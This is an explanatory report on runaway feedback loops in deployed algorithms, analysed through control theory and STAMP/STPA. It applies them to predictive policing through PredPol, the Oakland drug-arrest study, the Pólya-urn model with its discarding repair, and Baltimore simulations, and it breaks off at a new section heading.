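# Runaway feedback loops in deployed algorithms, analysed as failures of control

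## Feedback loops, control loops and the ways they fail

A runaway feedback loop occurs when a deployed algorithm's decisions shape the data it later learns from, and an early error grows with each round. The usual example is policing software that forecasts crime from the crimes patrols have found. Extra patrols in a district produce extra records there, which draw more patrols. Lenders, hiring firms and video platforms run systems with the same kind of loop. Engineers worked on such loops long before machine learning, mostly in machines that have to hold something steady, such as autopilots and chemical plants. They describe the harmful cases as failures of control, in which a controller did not keep a process within limits, often because its information was missing, wrong or out of date.

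### The parts of a control loop

In a living room heated by a boiler, the thermostat is the controller, the part that selects the action. The temperature of the room is the controlled process, and switching the boiler on or off is the control action. The 20 degrees on the dial is the target, which engineers also call the reference or set point. A thermometer in the wall unit is the feedback channel, which carries information about the room back to the controller.

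A control loop also includes a process model, the controller's picture of the process it controls. A thermostat's process model is its stored temperature reading, which it acts on instead of the temperature itself. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for safety engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) apply the same scheme to people, whose process model they call a mental model. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is descending when it is climbing may follow every procedure correctly and still do the wrong thing.

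The thermostat's loop is a balancing loop because cold triggers heating, which shrinks the deviation from the set temperature. If two wires were swapped so that the boiler fired when the room was too warm, the loop would become a reinforcing one, which enlarges any deviation it starts with. Engineers call balancing loops negative feedback and reinforcing loops positive feedback, but these terms cause confusion outside engineering. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that uses "negative feedback loop" for a process in which prison cuts people off from finance and so raises reoffending. The survey uses "negative" to mean harmful, whereas an engineer would call the loop positive because it reinforces itself.

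### Gain and delay

In the simplest case one number decides whether a deviation grows. Let x(t) be the deviation after t trips round the loop, and let each trip multiply it by g, the loop gain:

x(t+1) = g · x(t)

At g = 1.1 the deviation doubles in about seven trips (ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3), and after fifty trips it is 117 times its original size. At g = 0.9 it halves in about the same time, and after fifty trips half a per cent of it remains. After only three trips, the deviations are 1.33 and 0.73 times their original size, a difference that ordinary noise could hide, so a short trial of a deployed system is weak evidence of how it will behave in the long run. Calendar time is also a poor guide, because a news feed may complete a trip in an hour, while a mortgage lender may take several years.

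The equation lets a deviation grow forever, but real loops have limits. A police force, for example, cannot send more than all of its patrols to one district. Pagan and colleagues point out that positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, and that saturation (a ceiling on what the system can do) may bring a reinforcing loop to rest. The ceiling stops the deviation from growing but does not remove it.

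Balancing loops have their own way of going wrong, which is to correct too hard on old information. Let e(t) be the error at step t, and let the controller take away a multiple k of the error that its feedback reports, where the report is d steps old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k · e(t−d)

With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so this is the earlier equation with g = 1 − k. The error fades for any k between 0 and 2. Between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots and the error changes sign at every step, but it still shrinks. Delay quickly narrows this range. In the table, the room has been one degree too warm for some time, and the controller then starts to correct by the full error it measures (k = 1).

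| Age of the feedback | The error fades for | Course of the error at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | k between 0 and 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| One step old | k between 0 and 1 | 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and round again without end |
| Two steps old | k between 0 and about 0.62 | 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, and wider with each swing |

The limits on k can be found by trying a solution of the form e(t) = λᵗ, which turns the equation into λᵈ⁺¹ − λᵈ + k = 0. The error dies out when every root λ is smaller than 1 in absolute size, which holds for k between 0 and 2·sin(π/(4d+2)). This upper limit is 2, 1 and 0.62 for the rows of the table, and only 0.15 for feedback that is ten steps old. A correction that works perfectly on fresh data can therefore cause growing swings on stale data, even though the controller acts against each error it measures. The same thing can happen when someone runs a boiler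 by hand, adding heat because the radiators still feel cold and then opening the windows an hour later because the room is too hot.

### Missing, distorted and late feedback

Feedback can be missing entirely as well as late. Leveson and Thomas report that pilots using a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking the rudder pedals, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce the dip. Without that cue, the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Supplying the missing feedback was a better repair than buying stronger pedals or retraining the pilots.

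In other cases the feedback channel exists but misreports the state of the process. The software on the Mars Polar Lander was designed to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors in the landing legs signalled a touchdown. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, so the software cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had expected the sensors to respond this way, but the software requirements did not mention the false signal.

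Learning algorithms are prone to distorted feedback in which the controller's own actions determine what the channel reports. A thermostat hung directly above a radiator measures mostly the heat it has just switched on, while the far side of the room stays cold. Arrest records are a similarly distorted measure of crime, since they depend on where the police looked. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, list arrest records among the training labels used as proxies for an unmeasured outcome, and ask how well such records represent real crime across all parts of the population.

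Distorted or missing feedback can cause a runaway, in which the deviation grows until something outside the loop stops it, or a lock-in, in which the error persists without growing because the loop produces no data that could correct it. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rates some group of applicants as bad risks. The lender refuses them, so it never collects the repayment records that would expose the mistake. Its refusals would stay flat for years, and someone watching only for growth would miss the problem.

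### STAMP and STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a general theory of accidents on the idea of inadequate control. She presented it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) as STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods such as fault-tree analysis divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas explain that this approach assumes the parts behave the same alone as together and that no feedback loops connect them. An algorithm that retrains on the results of its own decisions violates the second assumption, because the retraining creates a feedback loop.

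The main evidence for the approach comes from accidents in which no part was broken. On Washington state ferries, rental cars once would not start on arrival and blocked the vessels until tow trucks came. The ferries were working, and so were the anti-theft devices that a rental company had installed in the cars. The devices disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry.

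STAMP extends the control loop upwards into organisations. For example, an aircraft's automation controls the brakes, the crew controls the automation, and air traffic control directs the crew, with commands going down and feedback coming up at each level. Regulation, law, insurance and workplace culture also count as forms of control. A line in such a diagram means only that one party can instruct another, which may not obey.

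STPA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method that turns this model into a hazard analysis. It has four steps.

1. Define the purpose. The analysts name the losses that stakeholders will not accept, such as deaths, and the hazards: states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, such as an aircraft that slows too little after landing.
2. Draw the control structure, with every controller, its control actions and its feedback. The drawing alone sometimes exposes a flaw, for instance a controller who must decide without the necessary feedback, or a report that goes to someone with no power to act on it.
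3. Find the unsafe control actions.
4. Explain how each of them could come about. The explanations bear the name loss scenarios.

For step 3, Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and illustrate them with an automatic wheel brake:

- The controller does not give the action when the process needs it: no braking after touchdown.
- It gives the action where the action does harm: braking during a normal takeoff.
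- It gives a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order: braking that begins too many seconds after touchdown.
- It stops the action too soon or applies it too long: the brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

They claim that the list is provably complete, counting excessive, insufficient and misdirected braking as sub-cases of a wrongly given action. Each entry has to state its context, because whether braking is safe depends on when it happens.

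Step 4 works backwards from an unsafe outcome, such as the brake staying off after landing, to its possible causes. The process model may still have the aircraft in the air because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly to register the touchdown. Or the command may go out correctly and the brake may not carry it out. This step leaves a good deal to the analyst. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for it, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

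STPA is deliberately a worst-case method. Analysts record an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, and they rank results by the severity of the losses without estimating how likely each path is. This guards against overconfidence in backup systems, but it produces a long list that can fail to distinguish unlikely dangers from daily ones.

### Whose target

A control failure implies a target, which some person or body must have set. Leveson and Thomas leave the choice of losses to "stakeholders" and mention managers, government regulations and customers as possible sources. These sources may conflict. A video feed that keeps people watching until three in the morning may meet the company's target exactly but keep viewers from meeting theirs.

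The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why it matters which harms are counted as losses. The state wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and the Dutch data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system to do so. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, interprets this as control with an inadequate process model, which covered the risk that a family was cheating but not what a false accusation would do to the family. He argues that if the model had included that harm, designers could have written safety constraints against it, including proper routes of appeal. But someone first had to regard the harm as a loss. Dobbe warns that system safety methods always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and he wants the people at risk to take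 part when analysts draw the control structure.

An algorithm can also be optimised for a different target from its stated purpose. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to the risk scores that doctors and pharmacists in many US states consult before supplying certain drugs. States adopted the scoring programmes to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the score's optimisation target was drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. Targeting diversion saves lives only if less diversion means fewer deaths, and nationally overdose deaths rose while diversion and opioid prescribing fell. These trends do not prove that the scores caused deaths, and the team worked from public manuals without access to the scoring system, but the trends do mean that the choice of target needs to be justified. Earlier researchers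 had found the same mismatch through longer investigations. The STPA team found it in the first steps of its analysis because those steps require analysts to state what the system is for.

### Five places where a decision can feed back

STAMP was designed for any system with a controller. Pagan and colleagues offer a more specific framework for algorithms that make predictions about people. In their framework, a person comes from a population, has certain real characteristics, appears in the data as a set of recorded features, and later produces an outcome, such as a repaid loan. A model trained on past features and outcomes makes a prediction, which leads to a decision. The decision can then affect any of the earlier stages, and each stage has its own feedback loop.

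| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up for later decisions | Speech recognition serves non-native speakers badly, and they stop using it |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics | A borrower repays a granted loan, and the credit score rises |
| Outcome | The result that the model tried to predict | A prediction of high risk brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |
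| Model | The data for the next round of training | A hiring model receives performance data only on people whom the firm hired |

Several loops can run at once, and lending can have all five. The type of loop affects where to look for the damage. Sampling and model loops make the data set unrepresentative of the population, while feature and outcome loops skew the measurements. An individual loop may change the world the data describe but leave the data accurate, so an audit of the data would find nothing wrong. Some loops also involve people's deliberate reactions, and Pagan and colleagues call these adversarial. For example, a loan applicant who opens several credit lines to improve a score changes the recorded features but not their ability to repay.

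Their simulations of a recommender system, with 1,000 users in two groups, show how far the results can diverge. In the sampling loop simulation, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 within 10,000 steps and stayed near that size. An engineer would call this end state stable, but that means only that the system has settled, not that the outcome is good.

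The feature loop, by contrast, reduced bias. At the start the system underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New observations gradually corrected the records, and after 50,000 steps the bias had practically vanished. The model loop fell in between. Prediction errors for one group disappeared quickly, while errors for the other lingered because the platform rarely showed that group the item and so had little data on how its members would react. This lock-in was not permanent, because measurement noise occasionally lifted someone in that group over the threshold and gave the platform data it would otherwise never have had.

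So the presence of a loop does not determine whether bias will grow. However, these are small simulations with invented users, and the helpful result depends on Pagan and colleagues' assumption that each new observation measures the user's interest accurately, because a loop corrects errors when its feedback is undistorted.

### Two traditions in one vocabulary

Dobbe and colleagues gave an early statement of the control reading of algorithmic harm in 2018. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had coined the term "emergent bias" in the 1990s for bias that appears only once people use a system, and Dobbe and colleagues interpreted it as a feedback problem. In their policing example, the police department is the decision maker, and the city and its citizens are the environment it acts on and observes. Pagan and colleagues took the language of dynamical systems from that paper and developed it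 into the five loops.

The other line of work starts from Leveson. In 2022, Dobbe applied seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI, along with four conditions for a controller, which must have a goal, a means of acting on the process, a means of observing it, and a model of it. Jatho and colleagues then ran the full STPA procedure on the prescription scores and on police facial recognition, where they listed 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions. They changed the method slightly by replacing the question about duration with one about excessive or insufficient degree. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report and extends the approach to the debate on advanced AI.

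Dynamical systems theory and STAMP both describe controllers and feedback, but they serve different purposes. Dynamical systems theory uses equations to calculate whether a loop is stable. STAMP maps who is responsible for what and which information reaches them; Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure is not an executable model. An STPA team can establish that a supervisor's reports arrive two steps late, but it cannot work out from its diagram that a correction of 0.7 will then cause growing swings while one of 0.5 will not. The handbook covers such problems as false beliefs in the process model about how the process behaves, but finding the right value requires the equations, which do not show who should have read the report.

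They also need numbers, but the loop itself has often shaped the data used to estimate them. Dobbe and colleagues point to closed-loop identification, a branch of engineering that builds models from data gathered while a controller is controlling the process. They doubt that its methods transfer directly to social systems, where outside influences such as the economy go unmodelled and effects take much longer to appear than in an aircraft or a power grid.

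## Police patrols sent where past patrols found crime

The American company PredPol sold police departments a program of the same name that forecasts where in a city crime will occur the next day. Its inventors took the idea from models of earthquake aftershocks. The program divides the map into squares and computes an expected rate of crime for each square n on day t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

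Here μₙ is the square's background rate, estimated from its history of recorded crime, and the sum runs over the crimes already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each crime initially raises the forecast by θω, and this increase fades at rate ω, much like the risk of aftershocks. Police send extra patrols to the squares with the highest forecasts. The formula does not use race, and according to The Markup (2021), the company says this rules out the civil rights violations possible with other systems. But the formula also leaves out any crime that nobody recorded.

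### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac examined what such a program does with biased records. They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, and for most offences no local one exists. Drug use is an exception because health surveys cover it, so they compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where the city's drug users live.

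Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland from a synthetic population, made up of invented residents whose age, gender, race, household income and home location match the 2010 census. A 2011 national survey gave them the probability that a person with a given profile had used illegal drugs in the past year, and they used these probabilities to randomly mark each invented resident as a user or a non-user. Whitcher notes in a column for the American Mathematical Society that they had to assume drug use in Oakland follows the national pattern. Lum and Isaac knew that some people lie about drugs in health surveys, but thought people had more reason to lie to the police.

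Estimated drug use was spread across the whole city and varied mainly with population density, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard. These two areas, with largely non-white and low-income populations, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It flagged the squares that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have come under targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across these groups. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum wrote that the patrols would have gone almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods.

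Oakland's police never patrolled on PredPol's advice, because they turned predictive policing down, as Motherboard reported in *Minority Retort*. The Markup points out that Lum and Isaac's study contains none of the predictions PredPol made for its customers. Another objection is that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac reply in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they chose drug crime because they could check it against a survey, and that any reasonable model trained on these records would have made very similar forecasts.

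A more awkward objection is that the estimate places drug users at home, while people also buy, sell and use drugs elsewhere. Lum and Isaac answer that about 65% of the incidents in the police data were for possession and that, according to research, most drug use happens indoors, in homes, at parties or in nightclubs. For the other third or so of the incidents, many of them presumably for dealing, a home address is a poor guide to where they happened. Drug activity away from home may well explain part of the difference between the maps, but it is hard to see how it could produce a factor of 200.

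Up to this point the simulation has no feedback loop, so the forecasts copy a bias in the records without adding to it. Lum and Isaac closed the loop in a further run: whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they raised the number of crimes observed there by 20% and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the squares it was already flagging. The objection about home addresses does not apply to this result, because it does not depend on where drug users live. But the result does rely on the 20% increase, which Lum and Isaac assumed for the experiment.

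### An urn as a model of the loop

The Oakland run gives one trajectory under one assumption, so it doesn't show how far the concentration would go or whether it would happen in a city with different crime rates. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) answers these questions for a drastically simplified city. It distinguishes *discovered* incidents, which officers find on patrol, from *reported* incidents, which residents bring to the police. The first version of the model includes only discovered incidents.

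The city has two areas, A and B, and one officer, who patrols one area each day. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. For every crime the officer finds, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

The target is that each area's share of the patrols should equal its share of the crime. Drawing from the urn would achieve this if the balls were a fair sample of crime in the city. To see whether they stay one, let x be the share of red balls, and let a and b be the average number of crimes the officer finds in a day in A and in B. Ensign and colleagues assume that a and b are the true crime rates, so the officer is a perfect observer of whichever area he is in. He is in A with probability x. An average day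 therefore adds a·x red balls and b·(1 − x) black ones, and with n balls in the urn the red share moves by about

Δx ≈ [(1 − x) · a·x − x · b·(1 − x)] / n = (a − b) · x(1 − x) / n

### Equal crime rates

When the two areas have the same crime rate, a − b is zero, so x has no average movement at any value. Nothing pulls the patrols towards an even split. A department that sends 90% of its patrols to A will find 90% of its crimes there, and the records will appear to justify the decision.

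Luck still moves the share from day to day, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, so the share eventually settles. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) traces the urn back to Eggenberger and Pólya, who introduced it in 1923 as a simple model of a contagious disease. The long-run share is a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_r, n_b), where n_r and n_b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, this distribution is flat, so the officer is as likely to end up spending 3% of his days in A as 50% or 97%.

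Larger starting numbers make the long-run share of patrols less random but not more accurate, because it stays close to the starting share. Ensign and colleagues took starting numbers from the Oakland data, including 609 drug incidents in the area with the most and 7 in an area chosen at random. If these two areas really had equal crime rates, and the officer found crimes one at a time, each should get half the patrols. The Beta distribution would instead give the second area 1.1% in the long run, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. This is a lock-in rather than a runaway because the error does not grow.

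### Unequal crime rates

If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a day in A and an 11% chance on a day in B, the average movement of x, A's share of the balls, is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. Renlund's theorems show that in this kind of urn, x converges with probability 1 to a point where the average movement is zero, and cannot converge to a point that the movement leads away from. The only points with zero movement are x = 0 and x = 1, and the movement leads away from x = 1. The share of patrols sent to B therefore approaches 100% with probability 1, although B has only 52.4% of the crime. This happens whatever the starting records, even if A begins with a thousand balls and B with one.

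With more than two areas, the same calculation sends every patrol to the area with the highest crime rate, however small its lead.

"With probability 1" is a statement about the limit, and the urn can take an extremely long time to get there. On the average path, black balls increase at the rate 0.11·(1 − x) and red ones at 0.10·x. Dividing one by the other gives

dn_B / dn_A = 1.1 · n_B / n_A

so n_B grows in proportion to n_A to the power 1.1. If each area starts with 100 balls, B receives two thirds of the patrols only when the urn holds 102,400 red balls and 204,800 black ones. At one patrol a day that takes about 7,900 years. A department with two almost equally troubled areas need not fear this runaway, though it should worry about the lock-in, which is there from the first day.

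Forecasts from real programs can change faster than those in the urn model. In the urn, a crime from ten years ago counts as much as one from yesterday, so changes slow as old records accumulate. PredPol's formula gives more weight to recent crimes, so a patrol's latest finds can noticeably shift the next forecast. The urn model also assumes that the officer visits each area some of the time. A department that always patrols the area with the most records would send him there from the first day and never learn anything about the other area.

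### Adding what residents report

Police departments also take calls from the public, and these calls come from an area whether or not an officer is there. Ensign and colleagues add them to the model by giving discovered incidents a weight w and reported ones a weight 1 − w. They assume that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. An average day then adds

- w·a·x + (1 − w)·a red balls, and
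- w·b·(1 − x) + (1 − w)·b black ones.

The share comes to rest when red balls make up the fraction x of the additions as well as of the urn. Writing this out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation for the resting share:

w(a − b)x² + (a + b − 2wa)x − a(1 − w) = 0

If crime rates are equal and w is below 1, the solution is x = ½. Even a small weight on residents' reports therefore removes the lock-in, given enough time, because the reports pull the share towards ½ and the discovered incidents do not pull it in either direction.

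The reports help less when the areas have different incident rates. The two Oakland areas with the most records have estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should receive 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7% of the patrols. Solving the equation gives the following shares.

| Weight of discovered crime (w) | Long-run share of patrols in the first area | Excess over the correct share |
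|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% | none |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 3.2 points |
| 0.9 | 77.6% | 20.9 points |
| 1 | 100% | 43.3 points |

The values for 0.5 and 0.9 were calculated for this report. The closed formula in the paper does not reproduce them, because it uses the root for the case in which area B has the higher rate. Here area A has the higher rate and that root is negative, so the other root applies.

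Ensign and colleagues conclude that reported incidents weaken the runaway but cannot remove it on their own. The table also shows that the size of the problem is not proportional to the weight. When the two channels count equally, the first area gets about three points too many, which a police chief might reasonably tolerate. Most of the damage comes when discovered incidents make up nearly all of the data, as they do for offences that residents seldom report. Drug possession has no victim to call the police, so Oakland's drug records were an unfavourable case, and the problem should be smaller for burglary.

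The last row again gives a limit. Starting from 609 and 379 records, the first area gets 61.6% of the patrols on the first day. On the urn's average path, its share rises to about 66% after a year, 76% after ten years and 85% after a century. The share starts five points above the correct one and is ten points above it a year later. That is a serious misallocation, but to the department it would look like a modest trend in local crime.

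### Discarding some of what patrols find

The repair that Ensign and colleagues propose is to throw away some of the discovered incidents before they enter the record, and to throw away more of them from areas that officers patrol often. In the two-area city, the department discards a crime found in A with probability x, which is the probability with which it sent the officer there, and a crime found in B with probability 1 − x. The average number of surviving crimes per day is

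- in A: a · x · (1 − x)
- in B: b · (1 − x) · x

These numbers are always in the ratio a to b. The patrols now affect how much the department learns in a day, but not what it learns about the difference between the areas. Repeating the earlier calculation with these numbers shows that the share of red balls settles at a / (a + b), the correct value, and returns there after a disturbance. Reported incidents already arrive in the ratio a to b, so the department can add them without discarding any.

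The method is a form of Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which survey statisticians use when some people were more likely than others to be sampled. They divide each answer by the probability that the survey included it, so a household with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten households, and one with a 1 in 2 chance counts as two. In the policing case, the weights would be 1/x for A and 1/(1 − x) for B, which are in the same proportion as (1 − x) and x, the probabilities of keeping a crime in the two areas. Discarding changes only the data going into the program, so the department can do it even with commercial software whose code it cannot see.

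Ensign and colleagues tested the discarding rule in simulation. They ran the urn 1,000 times with the Oakland figures. The patrol shares departed from the true crime shares without the rule and clustered around them with it. The team then replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm and simulated a year of patrols 300 times, with and without the rule, which again stopped the runaway. This second test matters more because the algebra above guarantees the result only for the urn, and PredPol's algorithm weights recent crimes and estimates its own background rates. But the test still uses simulated crime, in which the true rates are known and the officer sees everything.

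The repair has drawbacks. At the correct Oakland share, the department would discard 57% of the crimes found in the first area and 43% of those found in the second, so its forecasts would use only about half of the crimes its officers found. Police could still investigate the discarded incidents. Weighting incidents instead of discarding them keeps all the data, but a single crime in a rarely patrolled area then counts heavily, and the forecast may jump whenever an officer happens to find one.

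The department must also know how likely it was to send a patrol to each area, and many police records describe the crime but not how much searching went into finding it. An auditor who chose which AI developers to inspect from the results of past inspections would need the same kind of information. Every probability must also be above zero, because no weight can make up for missing data from a place that nobody visited. In machine learning, *exploration* means choosing an action partly to gather information. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) observes that deployed systems often do without it, for instance because the people who run them care more about short-term results. A police chief may find it hard to defend sending an officer to a quiet street to gather data.

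The repair also corrects only for *how often* officers were in an area. Lum and Isaac mention that officers may have incentives to look for more arrests while on patrol. If officers search twice as many people per shift in A as in B, they will find more crime per shift in A, and the weighted figures will still show more crime there.

In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) present another solution. Their algorithm also learns from the arrests that its own earlier allocations produced, and they prove that it overcomes the resulting loop. It treats each day's figures as *censored*, meaning that the arrests show how many offenders the police caught and not how many there were, and it estimates the underlying numbers accordingly. They tried it on crime data from Philadelphia. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, whereas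 Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues want as many arrests as possible, on condition that two people who commit the same crime in different districts have roughly equal chances of arrest. Both targets are defensible, but they can lead to different deployments, so a department that removed the feedback problem entirely would still have to choose between them.

### The control structure

The controller in this loop is the police department together with its forecasting program, and the control action in this example is sending the officer to area A.

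| Part of the loop | In the model city | What changes when the officer goes to A |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Patrol shares equal to crime shares | Nothing |
| Controlled process | Crime in A and B | Nothing, by assumption |
| First feedback channel | Incidents the officer discovers | It carries data from A and none from B |
| Second feedback channel | Incidents residents report | Nothing |
| Process model | The balls in the urn | Red balls accumulate, while black ones come only from residents' reports |

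Here the control action moves the sensor, in this case the patrols, and leaves the crime rate unchanged, whereas a thermostat changes the temperature it measures. The number of incidents discovered in A is the crime rate multiplied by the time an officer spent there. The count therefore depends on patrols as well as crime, and the department cannot separate the two without a record of its own patrols. Pagan and colleagues' scheme classifies this as a model loop.

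The earthquake models behind PredPol do not have this problem when they are used to forecast earthquakes. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), citing an article by Haskins, notes that seismographs are everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens. Forecasting aftershocks in one valley does not stop the instruments in the next valley from recording. PredPol applied the same mathematics to crime without a comparable network of fixed sensors.

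Residents' reports are the closest thing a police department has to that network. They are the only channel in the table that patrols do not influence, which is why giving them even a modest weight made such a difference in the calculation above. A crime database may combine discovered and reported incidents into one total, which loses this advantage. If the department stored them separately, it could compare the two channels area by area. Discovered crime that kept rising in an area while reported crime stayed flat would be a warning sign.

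Theorists call this kind of situation partial monitoring, meaning that the decision-maker receives feedback only after certain actions. According to *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021), *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), from the same group as the urn model, also applied the idea to predictions of reoffending. A prison authority finds out whether an inmate would reoffend only if it releases the inmate. Policing is an easier problem because the public can also report crimes, whereas nobody can report the crimes that a prisoner would have committed.

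### What the urn leaves out

Some of the model's simplifications are harmless. More officers would make each day's data less random but would not change the average movement. Extending the model from two areas to a whole map requires more computing but no new idea, and later work such as *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates all of Baltimore.

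The assumption that residents report crime at its true rate is more doubtful. Lum and Isaac expect reporting to vary with a community's trust in the police, and they think this may be a major source of bias in police data. They add that nobody knows how it compares with the bias from the police themselves, and that the balance probably depends on the type of crime. If people in A report only half of the crimes there, the second channel also settles on the wrong ratio. The repair does not correct this, because it adjusts only the discovered incidents.

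The model also leaves out the effect of patrols on crime, although reducing crime is their main purpose. Including this effect could completely change the result. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, suppose constant patrolling would cut an area's crime by a fifth, and less patrolling would cut it proportionately less. As the officer spends more time in B, he finds less crime per visit there, and the two areas yield equal numbers of crimes per visit when B has 71% of the patrols. The urn settles at that point instead of running to 100%. A complete runaway in this example requires that constant patrolling cut crime by less than one eleventh, or about 9%. Deterrence thus adds a balancing loop to the reinforcing one, and their relative strength has to be measured in the field.

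## Tests of the policing loop with city data and field trials

Researchers have simulated the patrol loop under more realistic conditions than the urn model's, using crime records from Baltimore, victim surveys from Bogotá and forecasting methods closer to commercial ones. The simulations usually reproduce the concentration of patrols, though its speed and even its direction depend on the data. Police departments have also run randomised trials of the forecasts, but these were designed to answer a different question and provide little evidence about the loop.

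### Three hundred days in Baltimore

Baltimore's police began using predictive software around 2018. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Samin Semsar and colleagues compared such software with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending patrols to places where crime has recently clustered. They treated the city's recorded crimes as the crimes that actually occurred and simulated 300 days of patrols from 1 January 2019. Each day a program placed officers according to the crimes police knew about. The simulation then determined which of that day's crimes police learned of and added only those to the data for the next day.

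Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the neighbourhood, so k officers detected it with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 75% for two officers and 94% for four. Each extra officer adds less than the last, whereas in the urn model detected crimes rise in proportion to patrols. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood.

The team compared PredPol's published algorithm with two hot spot maps. A program draws such a map by placing a smooth bump at the site of each recorded crime and adding the bumps together. One map used the last month of records and the other used about a year. The team ran each method in eight settings, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

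The team measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected. To assess racial fairness, they compared Black and White neighbourhoods' average share of the police, both on its own and relative to their share of crime. They measured inequality among individual neighbourhoods with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same amount and close to 1 when one has everything.

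Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police relative to crime in six. The one-month map, which is closest to ordinary hot spots policing, spread patrols least evenly in all eight. A city that dropped its forecasting software for the traditional method would therefore keep the feedback loop. The trends over time were less favourable to PredPol.

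| Change over the 300 days | PredPol | One-year map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods became more unequal | 8 of 8 settings | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime widened | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police share widened | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Inequality also grew faster under PredPol than under the other methods on most measures. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six settings. Using a full year of records probably helped, because one day's finds hardly change them, whereas PredPol gives recent finds extra weight.

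The racial gap did not always grow. Wherever it narrowed, Semsar and colleagues found that one group's neighbourhoods started with more police but the trend was toward the other group's. Such a gap shrinks to zero and may then widen in the opposite direction. They infer that amplification can subside and return as reported crime moves around the city, but their runs ended too early to show a full cycle.

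The direction of the shift in patrols also depended on the type of crime. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and the most frequently over-policed areas included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. A finding about drug arrests in Oakland therefore doesn't reliably predict which residents another city's program will over-police.

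The 300 days run from January to late October, so a seasonal shift in crime could look like the effect of feedback. All eight settings keep the loop closed, so there is no comparison in which the forecasts receive every crime. Chapman and colleagues made such a comparison in a 2022 study that Semsar and colleagues describe. PredPol's algorithm produced clear hot spots within 48 days on randomly distributed crime, but none formed when Chapman's team removed the effect of feedback.

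### When victims report at different rates

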